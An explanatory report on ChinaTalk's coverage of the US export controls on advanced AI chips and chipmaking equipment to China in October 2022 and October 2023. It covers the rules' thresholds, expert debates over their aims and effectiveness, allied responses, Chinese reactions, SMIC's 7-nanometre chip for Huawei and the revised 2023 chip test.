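# ChinaTalk on the US chip export controls of October 2022 and October 2023

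## What the October 2022 rules said and how ChinaTalk covered them

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful computer chips, the kind used to train artificial intelligence, and of the machines and expertise used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued these rules and tightened them on 17 October 2023. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, covered both sets of rules as they came out, mostly by interviewing people who knew the law or the industry.

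Jordan Schneider founded ChinaTalk and hosts its podcast. In October 2022 it was a side project to his full-time job at the Rhodium Group, a research firm. He reported a budget of $35,000 a year and just over 26,000 subscribers in a mid-2023 funding application, *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*. ChinaTalk now describes itself as a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and tells potential advertisers that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it. Its past funders include the AI developer Anthropic and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that published its own analyses of the October 2022 rules. Lawfare, a site on national security law, also distributes the podcast and states that it "exercises no editorial control" over the content.

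### Chips, and who can make them

Developers train an AI model on data and then run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Both take compute, meaning processing power, but training the largest models takes a great deal of it in one place. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the growth rates in Welch and Schneider's *AI Compute 101* (2023), an interview co-hosted by Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. Heim said that the compute used to train leading models had doubled about every six months for ten years, while chips double in power roughly every two years. At those rates, the compute used grows sixteenfold in the time a chip's power doubles. Developers closed the gap partly with more specialised chips, but largely by spending more and buying more chips, so a big training run came to use thousands of them at once.

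Most of these are GPUs, graphics processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. When thousands of them work on one job, they must constantly pass results to each other, so a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, matters nearly as much as its raw speed. A GPU in a games console works alone and needs little interconnect bandwidth.

Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design them. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to a broker's estimate that Gregory Allen cited in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The three leading suppliers of chip design software are all based in the United States, though one has a German parent. Nvidia owns no factories. In the second half of the interview, Welch and Schneider's *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations*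 (2023), Heim pointed out that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's A100 chips. TSMC depends on toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon.

In Schneider's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, chip analyst Doug O'Laughlin gave one reason why chipmaking is so hard for newcomers to copy. The basic steps have barely changed in fifty years, he said, and each generation repeats them at a smaller scale. The firms that have been at it longest therefore have the most know-how, while a newcomer has to get about a thousand steps right, over and over. Jay Goldberg, another analyst on the panel, supposed that some Chinese laboratory could already make very advanced chips, at perhaps one wafer (the silicon disc that holds a batch of chips) a day. He said a commercial plant makes 30,000 wafers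 a month.

### The rules, part by part

The rules filled more than a hundred pages. On Sunday 9 October, two days after they came out, Schneider asked Kevin Wolf to explain them. Wolf, a partner at the law firm Akin Gump, had worked on export controls for about thirty years, some of them at BIS, and he represented many of the affected companies. The transcript, Schneider and Zhang's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (2022), appeared on 11 October. Wolf's account is largely accurate when checked against the official text, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), with one or two small errors.

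**Chips and supercomputers.** An exporter needs a licence to send a chip to China if the chip meets two conditions. First, it can exchange data with other chips (ordinary working memory does not count) at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, across all connections and in both directions. Second, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is 4,800 or more. The rule multiplies by the number of bits because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reaches 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Allen's summary for CSIS gives the limit as 300 trillion operations a second, which is right only for 16-bit numbers.

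The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a very fast chip with a slower interconnect stayed legal to export, and Nvidia soon designed one. For restricted chips, BIS would review most licence applications with a "presumption of denial", so CSIS called the licence requirement a ban in practice. A companion rule required licences for many goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers.

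**Factories and equipment.** The second large block of rules concerned China's ability to make advanced chips itself. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology. BIS set limits for three kinds of chip, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists:

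- logic chips, which do the processing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

If a factory in China makes any of these, an exporter needs a licence to send it anything that falls under US export law, even an ordinary part. Exporters who do not know what a factory makes have to find out or, for many goods, apply for a licence. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones, which mattered to the South Korean and Taiwanese companies with plants in China. It also controlled exports of certain chipmaking machines (Wolf counted eleven types) to anywhere in China, and restricted parts for Chinese companies trying to build such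 machines.

The rules set limits at a level China had already reached. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out on the "Chip Avengers" panel that Chinese factories could already make logic chips at 14 to 16 nanometres and that the memory maker YMTC could make NAND at the threshold. The rules therefore affected existing production lines as well as future ones.

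A foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology or tools, and practically every advanced chip factory uses some. Without such a rule, the controls would do little, because TSMC could make a controlled chip in Taiwan and ship it to Shanghai. Wolf traced the idea to 1959. He had written two of these rules, for satellites and military items. The Trump administration used a foreign direct product rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020.

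Wolf told Schneider that there were three new rules, but the transcript merges the third with a different measure, the Unverified List. In the official text, two of the rules are new. One covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that are going to China, and the other covers goods for Chinese supercomputers. The third change widened an existing rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which exports need a licence. They include seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. BIS also requires a Chinese company that uses US software to design a chip above the threshold to get a licence before sending the design out of China for manufacture.

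Chorzempa noted that BIS had not extended these rules to ordinary logic or memory chips. As he read them, a Chinese company could still have TSMC make a 14-nanometre chip, as long as it was not an AI chip. This would not have helped the 28 listed organisations.

**US persons.** From 12 October, American citizens and companies needed a licence to ship equipment to China's advanced chip factories, help deliver it or service it, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. Wolf called this "really quite creative and novel". Earlier controls of this kind applied mainly when a person knew the work contributed to weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. The new rule applied even when the person could not tell what the chips were for. It affected people's jobs immediately. ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*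 counted at least 43 US citizens among the senior executives of Chinese chip firms.

In a separate rule on the same day, BIS added 31 entities to its Unverified List, which names companies whose good faith it has been unable to check, and removed nine. Wolf explained that a company on this list can still receive American goods, but only with extra paperwork and without the usual exemptions from licensing. *A Seismic Shift* describes listed companies as unable to receive any controlled items, which is too strong. The real threat was the Entity List. If the Chinese government held up an inspection for 60 days, BIS would put the company on the Unverified List, and after 60 more days it would begin moving the company to the Entity List.

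The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. A temporary licence let many foreign companies keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China until April 2023, as long as the final customers were elsewhere.

### What was new in law

BIS had used almost all of these instruments before, one at a time. Wolf compared export control to a stool with three legs: lists of goods, lists of customers, and controls on how the goods are used. The October rules used all three at once, along with limits on US persons, against a few technologies in a single country.

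The bigger break with past practice was in the choice of goods. Since 1996 the United States and its allies had worked mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments agree on common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Items were listed because they had some property that tied them to a weapon, such as Wolf's examples of resistance to radiation and a frequency that military radar uses. The lists were not aimed at particular countries. The chips in the October rules had no such property, and Wolf said that the "overwhelming number" of their applications were commercial. Anything modified for military use had been under a complete embargo to China for years. Now BIS was controlling ordinary commercial products for every buyer in China, saying it could no longer tell civilian buyers from military ones.

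Wolf also described "regional stability", the legal heading for the new controls, as a whole new reason for control. This is a slight overstatement, because the heading already existed and BIS added a new basis under it that applied to China.

The controls were unilateral, a word used in the official text. BIS had briefed and consulted allies beforehand, but US officials acknowledged that the allies had made no commitments. A company in Japan or the Netherlands that used no American technology, parts or staff could therefore keep selling to China.

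BIS did not ask for public comments before issuing the rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires public notice and comment for controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies, and Wolf remarked that the rules were all about such technologies but avoided the label. BIS cited urgency, relied on the act's general exemption for export rules, and took comments afterwards, until 12 December. Wolf suspected that BIS also wanted to avoid giving companies time to rush goods to China. Allen reported that Chinese buyers had been stockpiling chipmaking equipment anyway because they expected controls.

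### The coverage, October 2022 to October 2023

After the Wolf interview, Schneider brought together the four analysts he called the "Chip Avengers" for an episode released on 27 October 2022: Chorzempa, Goldberg, O'Laughlin and Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group. They discussed what the rules were for and how China might respond. At about the same time, Schneider published an essay in Noema magazine, *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*, which contrasted the controls with four decades in which Washington had mostly encouraged China's technical development.

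AI became the main focus of ChinaTalk's coverage in February 2023. ChinaTalk released the interview with Heim as a podcast early that month and published the transcript in two parts on 22 and 23 February. Much of the second part was about the use of chips in data centres outside China, which the rules did not cover. The panel met again in April, with some new members, and Welch and Schneider's *Chips Avengers! CHIPS Act, AI, and Beijing’s Revenge* (2023) again discussed whether the controls were aimed at China's military or at its whole economy.

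By then some people who worried mainly about the dangers of AI were listening. In his funding application to Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers give out money, Schneider listed the Wolf interview and the panel among ChinaTalk's best work. Joel Becker, a grantmaker there and a long-time listener, offered $10,000 and later another $5,000. He did so partly because he thought military competition could push governments into handing critical systems over to AI, and that it would help to know more about what China might do.

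In September 2023 Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone put the factory controls back in the news, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made its processor. ChinaTalk interviewed the chip analyst Dylan Patel about how SMIC had made the chip, whether it could go on to make AI chips as good as Nvidia's A100, and what BIS could still do about it. BIS published its revised rules on 17 October, and Schneider held another emergency panel to go through them.

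## The case for the controls and the doubts raised in 2022

### The argument for a larger lead

The Biden administration explained its thinking three weeks before it issued the October 2022 rules, when Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, spoke at a conference on emerging technology on 16 September. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three groups of technologies he expected to matter most over the next ten years. He said the United States had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". As an example of what export controls could do, he said Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into its military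 equipment. Schneider and Wolf both took this part of the speech to be about China, although Sullivan did not mention China in it.

Wolf called Sullivan's speech transformational. The 2018 export control act did not define what national security meant for goods with no direct link to weapons, and Wolf thought neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had defined it before the speech.

He then explained to Schneider how the idea led to controls on ordinary commercial chips. Modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips. Those chips require particular machines and software, and putting it all together takes the services of Americans. The October rules placed a control at each of these steps.

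Schneider suggested that America might instead simply want a long-term economic edge. Wolf replied that nothing in the rule pointed to a purely economic aim, and that BIS had made an effort to spare older kinds of chip, where much of the money is. But he had also described the technologies Sullivan chose as important to both a competitive economy and a modern military, so the economic and military aims were hard to separate even in his account.

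Gregory Allen made a more aggressive case in a paper for CSIS, not on ChinaTalk. He started from the criticism that the limits on Nvidia and AMD, made public in September, would help Chinese chip designers. Those designers had been unable to win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and unable to improve because they had too few customers. Banning Nvidia's best chips would give them customers and money. Allen thought this criticism would be right if Washington stopped there, but the October rules also blocked China's next moves by cutting off American chip design software, chipmaking machines and parts for those machines. He called these three and the AI chips themselves "chokepoints", and described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill".

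He also gave a reason for restricting all of China rather than only its military. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including one at the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building world-class supercomputers with Xeons it bought through shell companies. This is good evidence that a ban on selected buyers fails, but weaker evidence that a national ban works, since shell companies can also be set up outside China.

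Schneider's essay in Noema was mainly about how long the change would last. American policy had once been so conciliatory that Xi Jinping made his first trip to the United States, in 1980, with a Chinese military delegation that discussed cooperation on supercomputers and missiles. Donald Trump had acted against Huawei and the telecoms company ZTE, but he wavered over ZTE and let Huawei's Chinese competitors take over its phone sales. Schneider argued that now that a centrist Democrat had taken the harder line, a more conciliatory policy would not be an option "for a long time to come", and a Republican president would almost certainly add restrictions.

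That forecast held for the rest of Joe Biden's term but failed in one important case under Trump. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), which places these chips just below the American frontier.

Schneider also predicted that China would need "perhaps a decade or more" to make 7-nanometre chips at scale without American technology. The condition about American technology makes the prediction hard to test. SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's 2023 phone, but SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* points out that Chinese companies had kept importing billions of dollars' worth of advanced chipmaking equipment.

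His own doubts were that China might smuggle in enough chips to improve its missiles, and that more efficient training methods might make computing power less of a limit on AI. He expected Beijing to respond with more state money and more industrial espionage. He thought China could retaliate only weakly, because other countries could replace its rare earths or chip packaging after a few months to a year of disruption. He would judge the policy partly by whether it made a war over Taiwan more likely, because China would have less to lose from a blockade if it were already cut off from Taiwan's chip factories.

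### What were the rules for?

When Schneider asked the Chip Avengers panel whether the administration had done the right thing, Jay Goldberg answered, "right for what?" He could not tell what the government wanted to achieve. If it meant to restrict every civilian technology an army could use, it would be hurting Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and perhaps the car industry. He called that "essentially economic Cold War" and very different from cutting off missiles and supercomputers.

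Martin Chorzempa noted that the thresholds matched what Chinese factories could already make and what the GPU company Biren could already design. He concluded that Washington was trying to "roll back and degrade" what China could do, and that it had acted in a hurry. Reva Goujon agreed that the choice of thresholds looked intentional, since BIS could have drawn the line at 10 or 5 nanometres. Allen had read the rules the same way. He noted that BIS had barred even older American equipment from SMIC's 14-nanometre plant, and he thought the government wanted to put that production line out of business. Setting China back is compatible with Sullivan's formula, because it also widens the lead.

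Schneider pointed to a weakness in the military argument when he asked whether Goldberg's imagined laboratory, making one wafer a day, would already produce enough chips for missiles. If so, he said, "then it really is just an economic competition." Doug O'Laughlin answered that quantity matters. He said that all the wafers Chinese universities could make would equal three hours of production at TSMC, and that he had read that about 40 percent of the Chinese chips Russia was importing for its forces were defective. Goldberg doubted that China's army would need the laboratories at all, because it could buy chips on the open market through dozens of shell companies. Neither answer gives the missile argument much support. The case for the controls is stronger for AI, since a small supply of chips is of little use for training a large model.

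O'Laughlin himself objected to the list of tools, which he found "extremely arbitrary". He said it went into great detail on machines that deposit thin layers of metal but left out etching, the step that cuts patterns into a wafer. He also said the wording on ion implantation, which changes the electrical properties of silicon, was so vague that it could cover any ion implanter ever built. Wolf had also described the eleven newly controlled types of tool as deposition equipment in general. This mattered because factories use some of the same deposition methods for 28- and even 40-nanometre chips, the older kinds that Wolf believed BIS had meant to leave unrestricted.

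The panel suspected that the drafters knew some parts of the industry much better than others and had not asked for help. Sullivan had promised in September that companies could give their views "at the right time". The toolmaker Lam Research, by O'Laughlin's paraphrase, complained on an earnings call that it had had no say and almost no warning. Goldberg had heard that officials deliberately shut out certain industry bodies because they lobbied so effectively.

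### Whether China was failing anyway

Goldberg doubted that China's chip industry needed stopping. He said China had spent more than $100 billion over ten years and had "not actually advanced their ability to manufacture chips at all". In his account, SMIC was as far behind TSMC as ever, and China's thousands of chip design companies depended on TSMC like everyone else. He argued for letting an adversary carry on with a mistake, which here meant letting China spend $200 billion in the next decade.

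O'Laughlin offered YMTC as a counterexample, because its plans for future products were as good as its Western competitors'. He thought SMIC would also have been closer to TSMC without earlier American restrictions. He cited a book, *Tiger Technology*, on how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each built a chip industry. In each case, the state paid for years of losses while its companies narrowed the gap and eventually took the lead. He said China had "just found the playbook". Goldberg accepted the history but said that going from catching up to leading was much harder and that few economies had managed it. O'Laughlin thought Beijing would accept no financial return on its $100 billion if it got a chip industry.

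Goldberg's claim about the gap was better supported than the one about China's ability. According to Allen, SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel, which was late but still an advance. Chorzempa's observation about the thresholds would also make no sense if China had achieved nothing. The controls did not stop the spending. A few weeks later, Schneider passed on a Reuters report that Beijing was planning more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) of support for the industry over five years.

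Goujon worried that the United States might give up an advantage. China depended heavily on American suppliers, particularly for the older technology in everyday products, and some in Washington wanted to keep it that way. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised chip factories in the United States, allowed for this by letting companies that took the money still expand production of older chips in China for Chinese customers. But controls that extend to foreign-made goods can amount to a blacklist, she said, and suppliers can't keep a Chinese company dependent on them if they aren't able to sell to it. In January 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) published a similar argument against the chip ban itself, calling the ban a mistake that gave up long-term leverage over Chinese AI and sped up China's drive for independence.

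The disagreement depends on what China would have done without the controls. Schneider's essay gives a reason to think it would not have stayed dependent on foreign technology for long. He traced the Communist Party's wish for its own technology to Lenin and to Mao's experience of losing Soviet help with the atomic bomb, and he wrote that Beijing could never accept relying on the goodwill of the US Commerce Department. But Chinese factories had readily bought the best foreign machines, and the controls were likely to change that habit.

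### Acting without allies

Wolf supported the aim of the controls but had a serious reservation about the United States acting alone. In his experience, controls tend to work only when several countries share them. He thought the rules would "absolutely" work in the short term because American tools and software were so common in chipmaking, but that foreign companies would eventually fill the gap. Most of the affected American companies had foreign competitors that could remove American parts from their products, some overnight and others only after many years. Chorzempa expected companies with large Chinese sales to do this.

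The loss would also affect research. Wolf said that advanced technology companies sometimes spend 20 to 40 percent of their income on research and development, compared with 1 to 3 percent in the military industry, and that sales to China pay for much of the technology companies' research. If those sales go to a foreign competitor, its research budget grows and the American company's shrinks. He therefore insisted that the United States could not rely on keeping technology away from others and also had to "run faster", through measures such as the CHIPS Act.

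Some people concluded that Washington should have waited for its allies. Wolf took this argument seriously, and in his own practice he had seen foreign companies legally take business that was closed to Americans. But he thought that going first showed that the United States was serious, which could start a real negotiation. He was confident that a small group of allies would eventually join if Washington showed them its evidence, though he admitted, "I don't know what the right answer is".

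The allies moved fairly quickly. In early November 2022, US officials said they were in talks with several governments, including the Dutch (Reed Smith, *BIS unilaterally restricts China’s access to high performance chips*, 2022). By 26 January 2023, the press was reporting that Japan and the Netherlands would adopt controls similar to the American ones (Zhang and Welch, *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls*, 2023). Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, and in September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced machines that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. Neither government named China in its rules.

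So Wolf was right that acting first could bring allies in, at least the two that mattered most for equipment. Keeping allied controls aligned with US ones has been harder. The Biden administration issued four more sets of controls in its final months, and Allen and Goldston (2025), in *U.S. Allies' Export Controls*, were still examining whether allied governments had the legal powers to match them. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Lind and Mastanduno studied CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. They found that such controls tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect. CoCom caused repeated quarrels among allies and still did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and Lind and Mastanduno consider China better at getting around controls than the Soviet Union was.

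### Can export controls work for AI?

Schneider (2022) put this question in *Export Controls for AI* on 8 November to Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, research fellows at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They also discussed whether the United States had accidentally helped China build better missiles, and how export controls had made some American industries less competitive abroad.

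Weinstein and Hwang had already written a paper on the subject before the October rules, CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, which uses the decades-long US effort to keep satellite technology from rivals as a test case. They found that the controls reshaped supply chains and slowed rivals down but did not stop them. A determined country eventually gets the technology, though controls help determine when. Controls work best while a few suppliers in a few places make the product, and they lose most of their effect once it becomes a commodity. Weinstein and Hwang thought that even a temporary delay in AI could be worthwhile, but that controls were a "fundamentally limited" way to achieve it.

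By their own test, advanced chips are a better target than most technologies, because so few companies can make them or the machines behind them. But controls can also hurt American industry, and *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, describes a discouraging precedent. In the 1980s imported machine tools helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. The United States tightened its controls on such tools, and CEPA says this drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign ones.

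If the controls can at most gain the United States time, their value depends on how it uses that time. Goldberg had ended the Chip Avengers panel on this point. He supposed that America had gained ten years and asked whether it would use them to beat China or to build whatever came next.

### How China responded

The first public reaction in China was quiet. A Communist Party congress opened nine days after the rules came out, and ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* suggests that nobody wanted to draw attention to a setback at that time. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, and the Chinese semiconductor association made a similar complaint. The economist Larry Lang claimed that China's huge market would defeat American technology. Readers mocked him, and one asked, "can our market produce technology?"

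A popular WeChat account on the chip industry gave more practical advice, urging Chinese factories to stop chasing the most advanced processes and quickly expand their output of older chips, using Chinese machines where they could. The account argued that for a company on the Entity List, making 55- or 90-nanometre chips with Chinese tools was more realistic than making 7-nanometre chips with American ones. Above all, factories had to put Chinese equipment and materials first, because Chinese toolmakers could improve only by working with the factories that used their products. "We cannot return to the old ways," the author wrote. This is close to what Goujon and CNAS feared, that the controls would give Chinese factories a reason to help their local suppliers improve.

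Others were gloomier about how long that would take. In early 2023 Zhang and Welch translated an article by Wu Zihao, a former TSMC employee, which disappeared from WeChat within a day. Wu said that Chinese factories could easily make 14-nanometre and even 7-nanometre chips with the foreign equipment they had. With Chinese equipment alone, they would be limited to 28-nanometre chips in 2030, even if everything went well, and he had left lithography, the weakest part, out of his estimate. He blamed nationalist boasting for hiding this. Gu Wenjun, chief analyst at the research firm ICwise, wanted China to stay as close as possible to foreign suppliers. He argued that the Dutch and the Japanese had acted under American pressure and would still like to sell China tools for older chips.

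### The "annihilation" thread

The best-known Chinese reaction reached English readers through Schneider's Twitter account. In mid-October 2022 he posted a long thread saying that every American executive and engineer in China's chipmaking industry had resigned in a single day, after Biden supposedly forced them to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. The author wrote, "This is what annihilation looks like", and said that American suppliers had left overnight and the industry was "reduced to zero".

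These words were Schneider's translation of a Chinese thread by @lidangzzz, a technology influencer and entrepreneur who lived in the United States. *Is Biden wrecking the Chinese semi-conductor industry?*, a forum post that reproduces most of the English text, shows that he named this source near the top. But he introduced the translation by saying himself that the controls were "wreaking havoc" on China's chip industry. He added only at the end that the medium-term impact "may be a bit overstated", and that companies like Lam had probably just paused work while they checked the law. The next day, in *Export Controls, Xi's S&T Dreams, and "Technological Vassaldom"*, Schneider conceded that he should have made the authorship clearer. He thought the thread was useful as a sign of the mood in the Chinese industry, and he referred readers to Wolf for the law.

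The panic had some basis. Asia Times relayed a Taiwanese report that American engineers from Lam and two other toolmakers had begun to leave Chinese factories. Thubron, in *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*, reported that YMTC had asked employees with US citizenship or green cards to leave. In the mainstream press, Gordon (2022) wrote in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* that hundreds of Chinese-American executives could face the supposed choice between job and citizenship.

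The rule required a licence for certain kinds of work but did not take away anyone's citizenship. On 28 October BIS published its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022). The passage that ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* quotes exempts Americans who do clerical work, and those who develop or make chips without being directly involved in supplying or servicing equipment for an advanced factory. The law firm said this would have been useful to know on 7 October. Bloomberg published *US ban on Americans aiding China chip firms narrower than feared* (2022) on 1 November. In December the lawyers Whitten, Maberry and colleagues (2022) advised in *China Semiconductor Regulations, Episode II* that Americans could still legally contribute to Chinese chipmakers without giving up their citizenship. China's chip industry, which the controls had supposedly annihilated, was making 7-nanometre processors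 for Huawei less than a year after they were introduced.

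## The view that the rules were too loose, and the October 2023 tightening

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, at 7 nanometres. Both companies were on the Entity List, and the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to processes older than 14 nanometres. Dylan Patel of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis and Doug O'Laughlin discussed the phone on ChinaTalk in September (Zhang and Schneider, *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, 2023). Patel found the chip impressive because a phone processor combines many kinds of circuit, including a 5G modem, whereas SMIC had used its previous process for a Bitcoin-mining chip. O'Laughlin pointed out that Intel had struggled for years to reach the same level.

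Much depended on the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Patel disagreed with commentators who thought it was very low. Poor manufacturing usually makes chips of the same model perform differently, he argued, and the first speed tests of the phone showed little variation, though he admitted that this was soft evidence. Gregory Allen's industry sources put the yield at roughly 50 percent, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, while TSMC's early 7-nanometre production had reached 76 percent in 2017. At those rates, SMIC needed about 50 percent more wafers than TSMC to get the same number of working chips.

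### How SMIC got the machines

O'Laughlin explained that most machines sold for older chips also work for newer ones. The lithography machine determines how fine a pattern can be, and the other machines can usually match it. China could not buy the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but chipmakers can reach 7 nanometres with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Patel said that Intel had used one of these, ASML's 1980i, for its equivalent process, and that ASML could still sell it to China. He did not think the Entity List worked either. He said that licences were "handed out like candy" and that when the US government listed a company, new companies appeared, bought machines and passed some of them on to SMIC.

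Allen's research supports the point about machines. Industry sources told him a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when it moves from 14 nanometres to 10 or below. Yet under the 2020 licensing policy for SMIC, officials would by default deny licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and hardly any machine fits that description. Patel's claim about licences was partly out of date. The Commerce Department approved nearly $42 billion of sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, but after August 2021 it denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants. Allen's sources disagreed about shell companies. One called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were false.

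SMIC had also started early. It was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest and had been working on the process for the Huawei phone since at least early 2020. The phone is therefore good evidence that the October 2022 rules had failed to push SMIC back, rather than that gaps in them had let it reach 7 nanometres. The rules failed partly because Japan and the Netherlands were slow to join. In June and July 2023 China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

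### What a tighter blockade would cost

In ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023), Schneider explained why the administration had been cautious. It had feared that allies would reject tighter limits, had welcomed Chinese investment in older chips during a chip shortage, and had probably assumed that DUV machines could not make competitive AI chips. By September 2023, the allies had proved more willing than expected, China's growing share of the older-chip market had become a worry in itself, and SMIC was getting more out of DUV than many people had thought possible.

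Schneider thought that Washington could still stop China's progress by raising the threshold or by banning the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories, which would eventually stop working without it. That might put China a decade or more behind. But such a blockade would leave American companies with less money for research and lead foreign suppliers to design American technology out of their products, both of which Wolf had warned of in 2022. Beijing would retaliate against companies like Apple and Tesla, and technical progress would probably slow everywhere. Washington would also have to stop claiming that it was not trying to contain China, though Schneider doubted that Beijing believed this anyway.

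### The new test for chips

Nvidia had responded to the October 2022 rules by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800. They had the processing power of its A100 and H100 but a slower interconnect, so they met only one of the two conditions for control. BIS decided that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In the rules of 17 October 2023 it stopped using interconnect bandwidth and adopted two other measures, which CSET sets out:

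- **Total processing performance** is almost the same score as in the 2022 rules, trillions of operations per second times bit length. A chip that handles several bit lengths gets its highest score.
- **Performance density** is total processing performance divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The area excludes separate stacks of memory and any processor made with older, flat transistors.

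BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips. Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 alone would also have restricted old data centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates the newer, more efficient designs from the rest.

A chip designed or marketed for data centres now needs a full licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower notification tier covers data-centre chips that score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and those that score at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter has to apply to BIS 25 days before shipping a chip in this tier to China. Chips for other uses, such as games, fall into the notification tier only if they score 4,800 or more, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card does with a score of 5,280.

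Four Nvidia chips show what changed. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specifications. The think tank IFP puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which is a score of nearly 16,000 using the lower threshold of 1,600. The H800 has the same processing power as the H100. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the 2023 rules came out, has a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

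| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 chip test | Under the 2023 chip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | Below 600 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H800 | Nearly 16,000 | Below 600 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The A100 only just meets both of the 2022 conditions. The A800 and H800 avoided the 2022 controls because their interconnects were slower, but the 2023 rules covered them because a score of 4,800 was enough on its own. The H20 has a faster interconnect than the A100, but its score is low enough that the 2022 rules would not have restricted it. In 2023 it avoided even the notification tier, with a score 32 points below one band and a density 0.3 below the other. Its density is low because it uses the same large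 processor design as the H100 with only about 15 percent of the performance. Two smaller chips that Nvidia made for China also fall just below the limits. The L20 has a density of 3.13, where the limit is 3.2, and the L2 scores 1,544, where the limit is 1,600.

### "Near perfect"

Schneider recorded a panel on the day the rules came out, with Patel, O'Laughlin and Jon Y, who runs the Asianometry video channel, and began by calling it "irresponsible" to record so soon. The transcript, Pagoda Capital News's *New Export Controls!* (2023), appeared on 20 October. Patel said the new chip rule was "near perfect" at closing the gap Nvidia had used. He did not think anyone could now make a chip for China that performed anywhere near as well as those sold elsewhere.

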